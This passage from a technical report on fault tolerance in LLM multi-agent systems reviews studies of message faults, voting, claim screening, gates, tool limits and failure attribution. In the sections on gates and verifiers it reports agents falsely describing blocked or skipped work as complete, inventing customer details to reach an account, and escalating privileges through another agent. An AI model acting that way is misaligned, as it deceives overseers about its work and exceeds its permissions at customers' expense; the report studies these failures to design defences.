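Springdrift also passes on information about smaller failures. A worker can finish its task even though one of its tools failed, and 138 of the 3,797 tool calls did fail. The software records these errors and puts a warning in front of the worker's result to tell the coordinating model that it may be unreliable. The supervisor would receive a warning if the billing worker's order lookup failed and the worker guessed a date, but not if the lookup worked and the worker misread the date, because there would be no tool error to report. The evidence doesn't show how much the warnings help, because it comes from one installation with one user and Brady did not test the system with individual parts removed.

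One of the more serious faults in Springdrift came from a tool that let workers request human input. Nothing crashed and the messages arrived reliably, but the tool placed the workers' text in the main agent's input channel as though the user had typed it. The main agent detected odd patterns in its conversations and identified the cause, and Brady replaced the tool with structured results.

A restart works well against temporary problems, such as a dropped connection. But a model's mistake often depends on what it reads. If the software restores the billing worker's history, the restarted agent finds its own "4 September" there. If the agent starts with an empty context, the same model reads the same 09/04/2026 again. Li ran 868 situations twice, and the two runs agreed 96 percent of the time on whether a duplicate occurred. Some faults nearly always led to the same result, so this figure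 doesn't measure how often a restarted agent would repeat a misreading, but it does suggest that chance variation between runs is a weak safeguard. A restart is probably more likely to help if something changes, for example if the new worker receives the date with the month spelled out.

### Messages that arrive intact but wrong

Message queues, timeouts and restarts were built to handle components that stop or respond late. An LLM typically fails by sending a plausible but wrong message, and a queue delivers that message just as it would a correct one. Network software can detect bits that changed in transit, but this confirms only that "4 September" arrived as the billing worker sent it, not that the date is right.

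Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measured how visible different communication faults are. They introduced 15,882 faults into messages in three AutoGen workflows on 100 tasks. They called a failure silent if the run carried on with no immediate sign of trouble and later failed.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence lost or too late on its way to the agent that needs it | 0% |
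| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Outdated message delivered | 10.0% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |

The billing worker's wrong report has no missing fields, so it may well be harder to notice than anything in the table.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the two kinds of fault need different repairs. Resending messages and removing duplicates repaired 68 percent of 106 failures, while checking the evidence and fetching it again repaired the other 32 percent, and no failure responded to both. These percentages depend on which faults the researchers included. Fetching evidence again worked only when the new copy could travel by an unaffected route. In a chain, it rescued all 18 runs when the fault hit only the first message, and none when the fault also hit the replacement. In the refund case, asking the billing worker to repeat its answer uses the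 affected route, while looking up the card payment uses a new one.

In their comparison of topologies, a "flat" workflow succeeded in 53 percent of runs with faults, against about 3 percent for both a chain and a supervisor design. But the flat workflow was the chain with one extra link, which carried the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the decision. Five of the six faults in the main test affected the evidence on its way downstream, where that link could replace it. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced its evidence, the flat workflow did hardly any better than the others. A developer could presumably add such a link to a hierarchy too.

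The extra link also made little difference to silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 percent of runs in the chain and 16.6 percent in the flat workflow. They made up about a fifth of all failures in the chain but half of those in the flat workflow, which had far fewer visible failures.

The ranking can change when the agents are faulty. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced mistakes into agents' responses. A hierarchy lost 5.5 percent of its performance, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 percent for two other structures. In that hierarchy, one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, which gave the pair a chance to correct mistakes.

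### Which structures tolerate which faults?

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 types of fault in three systems, running each on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Their robustness score is the share of tasks that a system still completes with the fault, out of those it completes without one. The widest range of results comes from MetaGPT, in which agents with different roles write software in a fixed sequence:

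| Fault in MetaGPT | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Messages repeated, sent in circles or sent to the wrong agents | Over 93% |
| Important information lost | Over 90% |
| Plan that no agent can carry out | 44–56% |
| Invented or incorrect facts | 23–45% |
| Confused roles | 24–32% |
| Contradictory or vague task instructions | At most 14% |
| Agents accept others' claims without checking | 0% |

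Message faults did little harm because ordinary code dealt with them. MetaGPT discards repeated messages and gives each agent only those relevant to its role. Without such a filter, duplicates can mislead an agent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on page 4 of a website receives three copies of an instruction to go to the next page and ends up on page 7 instead of page 5. No comparable code can recognise an invented fact, so the agents had to detect it by reasoning. GPT-5 did this better than DeepSeek-V3, but still failed more than half the tasks.

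Table-Critic, in which a judge sends faulty answers back for revision, scored over 89 percent when plans were unworkable and 79 to 91 percent when roles were confused. This protection depended on the judge continuing to check answers. When the fault made the judge trust the other agents, the score fell to 6 percent with GPT-5 but only to 71 percent with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5, the stronger model, followed the corrupted instruction, which DeepSeek-V3 often ignored.

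A shared pool of messages also helped MetaGPT's agents, which could often find missing information there. In CAMEL, where two agents take turns, the loss of important information reduced the score to about 67 percent. But the three systems did different work (programming, questions about tables and online shopping), so the differences in their results can't be attributed entirely to their structures. Jia and colleagues tested message faults only in MetaGPT, because the other two had no separate message component to disturb.

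### Can agents outvote a faulty one?

Engineers also have methods for components that send wrong answers. They call a fault Byzantine if the component may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts that a system needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* Byzantine faults, but only 2*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* crashes.

The larger number is needed because *f* of the *n* agents may never reply, so the others must be able to decide after *n* − *f* replies. Up to *f* of those replies may be false, which leaves at least *n* − 2*f* true ones. The true replies are sure to outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*. Tolerating one faulty agent therefore takes at least four agents.

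*The Six Sigma Agent* treats a model's errors as crash faults, so it uses only 2*f* + 1 agents and a majority vote. The label doesn't quite fit, because a mistaken agent still votes, unlike a crashed one. But with three agents, two correct ones can outvote a mistaken one if reliable software collects and counts all three votes. Under either rule, the guarantee holds only while at most *f* agents are wrong, and agents that share a model tend to be wrong together.

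Suppose several agents vote on whether a date puts the day or the month first, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. In the last column, a shared misreading makes all of them wrong in 6 percent of cases, and their other errors are independent.

| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 6.0% |

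Extra voters remove the independent slips but can't bring the error rate below 6 percent.

Giving some votes more weight doesn't necessarily help. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) gives more weight to agents with higher confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that voting based on self-reported confidence assumes faulty agents will report it honestly. Its design instead has each receiver judge how credible the other agents' answers are. That deals with an agent that exaggerates its confidence, but a receiver running on the same model as the sender may share its misreading and find the wrong answer just as convincing.

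What the agents vote on also matters. In many schemes, a leader proposes an answer and the others accept or reject it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that such a vote can approve a poor answer from the leader, and that several faulty leaders in a row cause long delays. A supervisor can also lead voters to approve a poor answer by giving them only its own summary. If three policy workers each receive "purchased 4 September", they will probably all vote for the refund. They would have a chance to disagree if they read the order record themselves.

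## Which checks between agents stop a false claim, and what do they cost?

To stop a false purchase date, a system must check the content of the message. Developers can put these checks, or gates, on messages between agents, at the end of each stage of work, or before an agent uses a tool to act.

A toolkit's standard checks may not cover any of the messages between agents. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in a workflow, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. In the refund system, these would examine the customer's message and the final reply, but not the billing worker's report to the supervisor. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, in this case the payment function.

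### Screening messages claim by claim

Xie and colleagues built a software layer that intercepts every message between agents and leaves the connections among them unchanged. It keeps a record of confirmed claims and trusts a new claim only if that record or outside evidence supports it. Each message goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into single claims, each small enough to check on its own.
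2. A small language model compares each claim with the confirmed ones. It labels the claim green if they imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
3. The layer accepts green claims and rejects red ones. In Speed mode, it forwards yellow claims with a tag that marks them as uncertain. In Balanced mode, it verifies yellow claims from influential agents, such as a hub, and tags the rest. In Strict mode, it verifies them all.
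4. To verify a claim, the layer looks for evidence in a knowledge base and has GPT-4o-mini judge it. The claim turns green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence doesn't settle the matter.
5. If any claim is red, the layer holds back the whole message. It returns the rejected claims to the sender with the evidence against them and an instruction to rewrite. Otherwise it sends the message on.
6. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, the layer gives up. It deletes claims that are still red and forwards those that are still yellow with a high-risk tag.

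Suppose the billing worker writes, "Order 1042 was for a kettle. The customer bought it on 4 September 2026, so the 60-day refund period is still running." The layer has already confirmed the item ordered and the shop's 30-day refund period.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The order was for a kettle | Green | A confirmed claim implies it |
| The refund period is 60 days | Red | It contradicts the confirmed 30 days |
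| The customer bought the kettle on 4 September | Yellow | No confirmed claim supports or contradicts it |

The layer returns the message, and the worker corrects the refund period and resends it. In Speed mode, the wrong date now reaches the supervisor with a tag. Balanced mode also lets the date through, because the billing worker isn't a hub, but verifies it when the supervisor repeats it to the policy worker. Strict mode verifies it immediately.

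The result then depends on the knowledge base. If it contains the card payment of 9 April, the date turns red and the worker receives that evidence. If it contains only the order record, GPT-4o-mini has to interpret 09/04/2026 and may read the month first, as the worker did. In that case, the layer would confirm 4 September and, if the policy worker later reported 9 April, block the correct date as a contradiction.

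### How often did it stop the claim?

Xie and colleagues planted false claims in three frameworks working on data analysis, maths and science questions, and compared their layer with three other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail, a guardrail, checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks whether one agent may pass work to another and, if it may not, looks for a different route.

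| Defence | Final result free of the planted claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable clean result | Seconds per usable clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

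AGrail and the control-flow guard often kept false claims from spreading by stopping the work. With one type of planted claim in AutoGen, AGrail kept 89 percent of final results clean, but none of them was usable. A refund system that rejected every request could also score well on the share of clean results. Xie and colleagues' layer removes individual claims and leaves the rest of the message for the next agent to use.

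The token figures average only the runs that produced a usable clean result, so they understate the tokens needed by methods that usually fail. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, Speed mode needs roughly 24,000 tokens for each usable clean result, self-reflection 40,000 and AGrail 180,000. But every run contained a planted false claim. In ordinary work, where most messages are sound, the methods with lower token figures would waste fewer runs and compare better than they do here.

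Strict mode used nearly twice as many tokens as Balanced mode and gained a percentage point or two. It also wasn't better everywhere, as the averages for each framework show:

| Framework | Topology | Speed | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 76% | 86% | 85% |

The figures are the percentages of final results that did not contain the planted claim. The layer did worst in LangGraph, the framework whose structure is closest to the refund system's. With one type of persuasive claim, each of the three modes stopped it in 77 percent of LangGraph runs. With another type, Speed mode stopped it in 58 percent and the other two modes in about 85 percent. The topology may not be the cause, since each topology had only one framework in this test, and LangGraph and CrewAI, which both use a star topology,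 differed widely in how easily they spread such claims.

### Why does detection need blocking?

To find out which parts of the layer matter, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time from Strict mode:

| Version | Final result free of the planted claim | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Without screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without blocking or returning claims | 3.1% | 34,991 |
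| No layer at all | 2.2% | 7,365 |

Without blocking, the layer used almost five times as many tokens as no layer and achieved practically nothing more, because the false claims it found still reached the next agent. The 40 percent average for whole messages has a standard deviation of 49 points, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign of instability. But any average of 40 percent has that standard deviation when each outcome is either clean or infected.

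The ablation also helps explain the 89 percent result for Speed mode, which forwards uncertain claims with only a tag. That result probably came from blocking claims that contradicted the confirmed record rather than from the tags. The test tasks specified data sources or target facts, so a planted claim often had something to contradict. The billing worker's date may have nothing to contradict until someone looks up the card payment, so Speed mode would probably do worse on it.

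### Which mistakes can a screen afford?

If a screen labels a false claim green, the claim is added to the confirmed record, whereas labelling a true claim yellow only causes extra verification. Xie and colleagues therefore chose a cautious comparison model, DeBERTa-v3-small. It was right on 71 percent of human-labelled claims, against 79 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but it gave a green label to only 2.3 percent of the claims that the evidence did not support, compared with 20.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

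These percentages fit a test set of 52 claims, 44 of them unsupported, so the 2.3 percent would be a single mistake. The small model would also have recognised only four of the eight supported claims. A larger version was right 83 percent of the time and passed no unsupported claims, but the researchers used the small one because they had limited computing power.

### Evidence that the work was done

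At the end of a stage, a gate can check whether the worker completed every required step. The worker's own report is poor evidence, because an agent can skip a step and still report it as finished. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the report with files that software can inspect.

In StateGate, an orchestrator made of ordinary code runs one stage at a time and gives the agent only that stage's instructions and tools. The agent can record work as finished, but only the orchestrator can write the official record. A validator then looks for the required files on disk. If any are missing, the orchestrator reruns the stage with a list of them, and stops the run after a set number of retries.

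Software can enforce only rules with a definite test, such as a value in a file, a minimum number of files or a list of permitted tools. A rule such as "write a considerate email" has to stay in the agent's instructions.

Huang and colleagues argue for moving rules out of the instructions and into software. If an agent follows each of *m* instructions independently with probability *q*, it follows all of them with probability *q*ᵐ, which is 36 percent for 20 instructions and *q* = 0.95. If software judges each step instead and errs with probability *e*, the corresponding probability is (1 − *e*)ᵐ, or 98 percent for *e* = 0.001. The 98 percent is better read as the chance that the gates judge every step correctly. A gate can't make an agent do the work, so some of those runs will stop before the work is done.

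They tested four set-ups on a security audit in which finding a hidden flaw required the agent to complete every stage:

| Set-up | Time | Source files produced | Source files analysed | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 35 min | 6 | 6 | No |
| LangGraph without gates | 55 min | 0 | 0 | No |
| LangGraph with gates that accept the agent's report | 80 min | 25,232 | 19 | No |
| StateGate | 67 min | 178 | 178 | Yes |

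In the LangGraph run with gates, the agent produced over 25,000 files but analysed 19, so a count of output can be misleading. But the comparison covers a single task, so it is weak evidence of how often StateGate would succeed where the others fail. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their gates ensure that an agent carries out the steps, not that it reasons correctly. In the refund system, a gate could require a saved copy of the card payment before any money leaves the account. This would stop a policy worker that skipped the lookup, but not one that saved the record and misread it.

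Some gates never stop anything. StateGate tests for this by damaging simulated files and confirming that the relevant gate reports a failure. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a gate that approves every plan. A teammate can send its plan to the lead agent for approval, but the software approves it on arrival, without the lead's review. The teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts. Developers can add a working gate by attaching a program that runs when an agent marks a task complete and can refuse the completion and send feedback.

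### Advice or enforcement?

A gate can warn an agent that a step isn't allowed, or block the step. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared the two in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* They gave an agent a purchasing plan with steps such as requesting quotes, choosing a supplier and placing the order. Over 44 turns, a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished steps again. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out every permitted request exactly once and did nothing else. The table shows the share of runs with ten-step plans that succeeded.

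| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, plus software that blocks forbidden steps | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Showing the agent accurate information often wasn't enough. In one run, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then did it again. Models that reasoned before each reply obeyed the instructions more often, and for them enforcement was no longer significantly better than instructions in statistical tests. Without reasoning, the larger model's gain from enforcement also depended on counting some refusals as repeated actions when they cited an old order number.

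An enforced gate is only as reliable as the information it uses. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted the gate's record about 0.8 times per run, success fell from 98 to 72 percent, and at about 6.5 corruptions per run it fell to 6 percent. Rewording the user's requests lowered the accuracy of a model that matched requests to steps from 100 to just under 98 percent, and success with the enforced gate fell from 100 to 78 percent. Over 44 turns, an error rate of 2.4 percent means about one misunderstood request per run, which is enough to make the run fail.

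A gate also has to notify the agent when it blocks something. The smaller model's replies described the work as complete in 70 of 86 cases where the gate had refused it. A notice of the refusal in the same turn eliminated these false reports.

Tests outside the researchers' own set-up had mixed results. On an airline customer-service benchmark, the gate raised the larger model's success rate from 39 to 54 percent but made no difference to the smaller one, which rarely broke the rules. On another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when a task was due. There, a gate that enforced a model's judgement lowered the smaller model's score from 0.63 to 0.55. It refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct choices.

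For the refund, these results support enforcing facts that software can verify, such as whether the shop has already paid. They give less support for enforcing a model's view that the customer's complaint sounds genuine. All the experiments used a single agent, so they don't show how a gate works when several agents update its record.

### Limiting what each worker can do

If a false claim gets past every check, limiting an agent's tools can still restrict the damage. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* gives the example of a document reviewer that can read and search files but has no tool for changing them. The developer has to set this limit, because a subagent without a tool list inherits every tool available to subagents. In the drug-discovery system Mozi, Cao and colleagues wrote the limits into the software, so a research worker can't start resource-intensive simulations of how molecules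 bind. A permissive mode removes these limits for debugging, and the developers must remember to turn it off.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which a developer can apply least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the access it needs. In the refund system they might look like this:

| What the limit covers | Example |
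|---|---|
| Which tools an agent has | The policy worker has no payment function |
| When it may use them | The payment function works only after a recorded verdict |
| What it may enter | The billing worker can pay only the original card, up to the price of the order |
| What it gets back | The notification worker's order lookup leaves out the fraud note |
| What it may delegate | A helper that the billing worker starts can read orders but not make payments |

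None of these limits corrects the false claim. The billing worker still uses 4 September as the purchase date, and the shop still refunds an ineligible customer, but the shop can lose no more than the price of one kettle on that order.

An agent can also get around limits on its own tools by asking another agent to act. Ji and Wu (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe a version of the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which a program with authority misuses it on behalf of one without. For example, the notification worker can't pay anyone, but if it reports that the shop has approved a refund, the supervisor might order the billing worker to pay. Ji and Wu's system tracks how information moves between agents and tools and applies its rules to that flow. They report few false alarms and little added delay. The refund system could guard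 against this case more simply by having the payment function accept a verdict only from the policy worker's own entry in the case record.

### What does checking cost?

Checking every action can add a lot of overhead and achieve little. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They compared an agent working alone with a version that had a planner and a verifier, all using the same model. The verifier had access to the company's rules, and the agent could revise a blocked action up to three times. The researchers counted a success as safe only if the agent broke none of the rules. Changing an order before establishing the customer's identity, for example, would break one.

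| Model and setting | All successes, alone | Safe successes, alone | All successes, with verifier | Safe successes, with verifier | Tokens compared with alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0% | 23.3% | 0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

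The planner adds some of the overhead, so the table overstates how much the verifier adds. Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted 94 percent of forbidden actions for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where nearly all of that model's successes still broke a rule. Most of its violations involved invented customer or order details. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, and the system gave it access to an account. A verifier that reads only text can't easily tell whether such details came from the customer or the model. Sah and colleagues propose having software reject any identifier that doesn't appear in earlier tool results, but they have not tested this.

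More retries probably wouldn't have helped. In 28 runs, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded. The agents in Xie and colleagues' tests recovered much more often, but they only had to avoid one planted claim, not follow every rule. The models in *The Verifier Tax* were also small, and stronger ones might recover better. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates confidence in the finding as very low because no independent team has replicated it. It also warns that a blocked agent may look for another way to reach the same goal, so it recommends checking whole plans as well as single actions.

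False alarms add up when every message has to pass a check. If a check wrongly stops 3 percent of sound messages and a case involves eight messages, it will interrupt 22 percent of sound cases at least once (1 − 0.97⁸). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging permission systems by their wrongful refusals, delay and burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent.

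Developers can reduce the delay by running a check while the agent works. OpenAI's JavaScript toolkit runs input checks this way by default, according to its *Guardrails* documentation. But the agent may already have used a tool by the time the check fails, so a check on a payment should finish before the payment starts. When a person has to approve the action, OpenAI's toolkit can save the paused run and resume it later.

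Whether a check is worth running depends mostly on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose that without a check, 2 percent of £40 refunds would go to ineligible customers. A check that catches three quarters of these prevents an average of 60p in losses per case. If it costs 10p to run and wrongly stops 3 percent of sound cases, at £4 each in staff time, its total cost is about 22p per case. It would pay for itself if more than about 0.7 percent of cases contained such a mistake. For an internal note where a mistake costs £1, the same check would prevent only 1.5p in losses per case at the same 2 percent error rate.

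## Can the system find an error afterwards and undo it?

No check catches every mistake, so the shop will sometimes discover a wrong purchase date after its agents have acted on it. An employee then has to work out where the date came from, what later work relied on it, and how much of that work the shop can still undo.

### The cost of waiting

If someone corrects the date as soon as the billing worker reports it, only one entry has to change. A few steps later, the case also contains a verdict, a payment and an email that are all consistent with 4 September, so the correction contradicts everything else an agent reads. Xie and colleagues call this growing resistance to correction "consensus inertia". They argue that an early error becomes part of the assumptions, code outlines and test criteria that later steps build on, so a late correction conflicts with all of that work.

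To measure the effect, they intervened at different points in a run and counted "polluted rounds", a measure of how much erroneous context the agents had produced before each intervention.

| Intervention at | Agent targeted | Polluted rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| Step 4 | Quality-assurance engineer | 2.9 |
| Step 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

The count could hardly have fallen, because erroneous context accumulates until someone intervenes. It measures how much material a late correction has to compete with, not whether the agents accepted the correction, so a correction at step 6 may have worked as well as one at step 2. There is some reason to doubt that agents readily accept corrections, though, because those in the failed runs of *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* seldom acted on available evidence against an error.

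### What tends to go wrong

Researchers have sorted large numbers of failed runs into types, which gives a developer some idea of where to look. The taxonomy that later papers cite most often here is MAST, from 2025. It distinguishes 14 failure modes and draws on more than 1,600 recorded runs, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). The modes fall into three categories:

| Category | Typical failures | In the refund system |
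|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps, losing the conversation history | The billing worker looks up the same order again and again |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | The policy worker doesn't ask whether the day or the month comes first |
| Task verification | Missing or faulty checks of the result | No agent compares the purchase date with the card payment |

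MAST's categories come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of MAST's failure modes, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own private context. Agents that belong to different companies have other problems, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

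A shop could also classify its own failures, and it would find the broad categories quickly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories and 26 specific labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 6 categories but only 81 percent of the labels. Misreading a tool's output, the billing worker's mistake, was one of the rarest labels, so the shop could study dozens of failures without seeing it.

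### Which agent, and which step?

Attribution means finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. Tests of attribution start from a failed run, as *CatchBench* (2026) notes, so they assume that someone has already noticed the failure. But wrong runs often finish without any error signal, according to *MAESTRO* (2026). In the refund case, the error might go unnoticed until an employee compares refunds with card payments a week later.

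Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the error to look for in a failed run. The pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error if replacing agent *i*'s action at step *t* with a correct one would make the run succeed, with everything before that step unchanged and everything after it allowed to adjust. If several pairs qualify, the earliest one counts.

In the refund case, correcting either the billing worker's report or the policy worker's verdict would lead to the right outcome. Under the rule, the decisive error is the billing worker's because it acted first. But the best place for a repair may be elsewhere, since having the policy worker look up the card payment would stop this error and others like it. The definition also covers only agents' actions, so the order record's ambiguous date format can never be the decisive error, even if spelling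 out the month would be the simplest fix.

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to build the Who&When benchmark, which has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first answers. The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the errors by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake.

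| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

These are averages over two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task. No single method achieved both best scores, and the best score for steps was only slightly above chance. In logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps. But when Zhang and colleagues added up the results for one system, each method identified the same agent as the experts did as the most frequent source of failure. A developer could therefore use even weak attribution to decide which agent to improve, but not to determine what went wrong in a particular customer's case.

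### Better scores since then

Attribution has improved a good deal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a method based on causal inference that found the right step in 36.2 percent of cases, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier methods. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, concentrate on handoffs. Their method uses Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. It works in three stages:

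1. For each step, Jev estimates which earlier steps it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. For up to two likely sources per step, Jev judges whether the receiving agent used the source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
3. Jev reads the full log together with these findings and chooses the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one with no finding against it.

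In one of the paper's examples, a program correctly reports that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent reads the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the answer back to the program would not reveal the mistake, because the program's output was right. The error arose when the next agent read that output, as with the billing worker's date.

The table shows how often each approach found the right step without knowing the right answer to the task:

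| Failed runs | GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | Jev, whole log | Jev with BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors, Magentic-One | 3.5% | 24.1% | 31.0% |
| Natural errors, automatically built teams | 13.5% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Planted errors, Magentic-One | | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Planted errors, debating agents (DyLAN) | | 52.6% | 56.6% |
| Planted errors, MetaGPT | | 54.3% | 65.4% |

On the natural errors, most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with Jev, and the handoff audits added less. In the first row, which covers 58 runs, BLADE beat reading the whole log by four runs, and repeated halving with Jev did as well as BLADE. The audits do seem to help, since adding them to the dependency links raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four sets where Guo and colleagues tested this. The whole method, including the audits, cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs.

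Planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. The planted errors come from Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs that *ReCast* (2026) describes. Its makers planted an error in a successful run and kept the run if it then failed, so they know the true cause. But the planted error may stand out from the text around it. When the audit flagged a decision as introducing an error, that decision was the decisive step 59.5 percent of the time in planted Magentic-One runs and 11.9 percent of the time in natural ones. Length may explain part of the difference in accuracy. BLADE found 78.8 percent of decisive steps in planted runs with four to seven agent steps but 56.1 percent in longer ones, and natural Magentic-One runs can exceed 100 steps.

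For natural errors, the experts' labels are also open to dispute. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has experts label the same failures from several perspectives because more than one attribution can be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several agents often make mistakes in the same run, and that judging which was the most severe can be subjective. An accuracy of 31 percent therefore measures agreement with the step the experts chose, and some answers scored as wrong may be defensible.

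### Subtracting inherited damage

Yu and colleagues look for a faulty agent by comparing the failed run with a healthy run of the same task. The agent whose output changed most isn't necessarily at fault, because it may have received bad material. Their method therefore gives each agent *v* a score for the damage that its sources don't explain:

*r*ᵥ = max(0, Δ*h*ᵥ − Σᵤ *w*ᵥᵤ Δ*h*ᵤ)

Here Δ*h*ᵥ is how much worse agent *v* performed than in the healthy run, and *w*ᵥᵤ is how strongly a decline in agent *u* usually affects agent *v*. Suppose the billing worker and the policy worker both fail to produce anything useful, so each has a decline of 1. If the weight from the billing worker to the policy worker is 0.9, the policy worker's score is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. No other faulty agent affects the billing worker, so its score stays at 1 and the method selects it.

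Yu and colleagues tested their method for locating faults by disabling the first agent in a workflow, so that it returned only a placeholder. The method located the fault 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for choosing the largest local change, and false positives fell from 23 to 5 percent.

The method would probably miss a misread date. The AI judge in this test checked only whether an agent had produced a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct, so a billing worker that reported 4 September would show no decline. The shop would also need a healthy run of the same case, and if it had one, it could just compare the two dates.

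In a separate test, Yu and colleagues disabled one or two agents, then let each repair method restore one agent's original instructions before running the workflow again. Accuracy was about 17 percent with the faults, 31 percent after their method chose which agent to restore, and 32 percent in healthy runs. The recovery was nearly full, but the researchers already had the correct instructions, whereas in the refund system someone still has to find the correct date.

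### Going back to an earlier state

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. Restoring one from before the billing worker's report removes the wrong date and everything the agents did afterwards, including work that had nothing to do with the date. A checkpoint from after the report still contains the error, so the shop has to keep checkpoints for at least as long as errors take to surface, which is a week in this case. It also has to restore the agents' context windows, or the policy worker will still have 4 September in its context. As with a restart, the billing worker may repeat its mistake unless something changes.

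Software can use an event log to rebuild the state without the wrong entry, but only from what the log contains. The conversation log that dos Santos Filho built for programming assistants records the visible text but not tool calls. In a refund system with such a log, an employee could see that the billing worker wrote "4 September" but not the database result that the worker misread.

Logs can also help with tracing. Xie and colleagues designed their screening layer so that it can also process old logs, including those from systems that never used it. The layer links related claims so that an auditor can trace a false claim to its source. They tested only the live version.

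### Withdrawing what followed from the date

A more selective method than a checkpoint is truth maintenance, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979 and which influenced BLADE. The system stores the reasons for each conclusion, so that it can revise the conclusion when a reason falls away. For the wrong date, this would work as follows:

1. The software marks the date as withdrawn but keeps it visible.
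2. It finds every entry that gives the date as a reason.
3. It keeps an entry if another complete reason supports it, and otherwise withdraws that entry too.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each newly withdrawn entry until nothing more changes.

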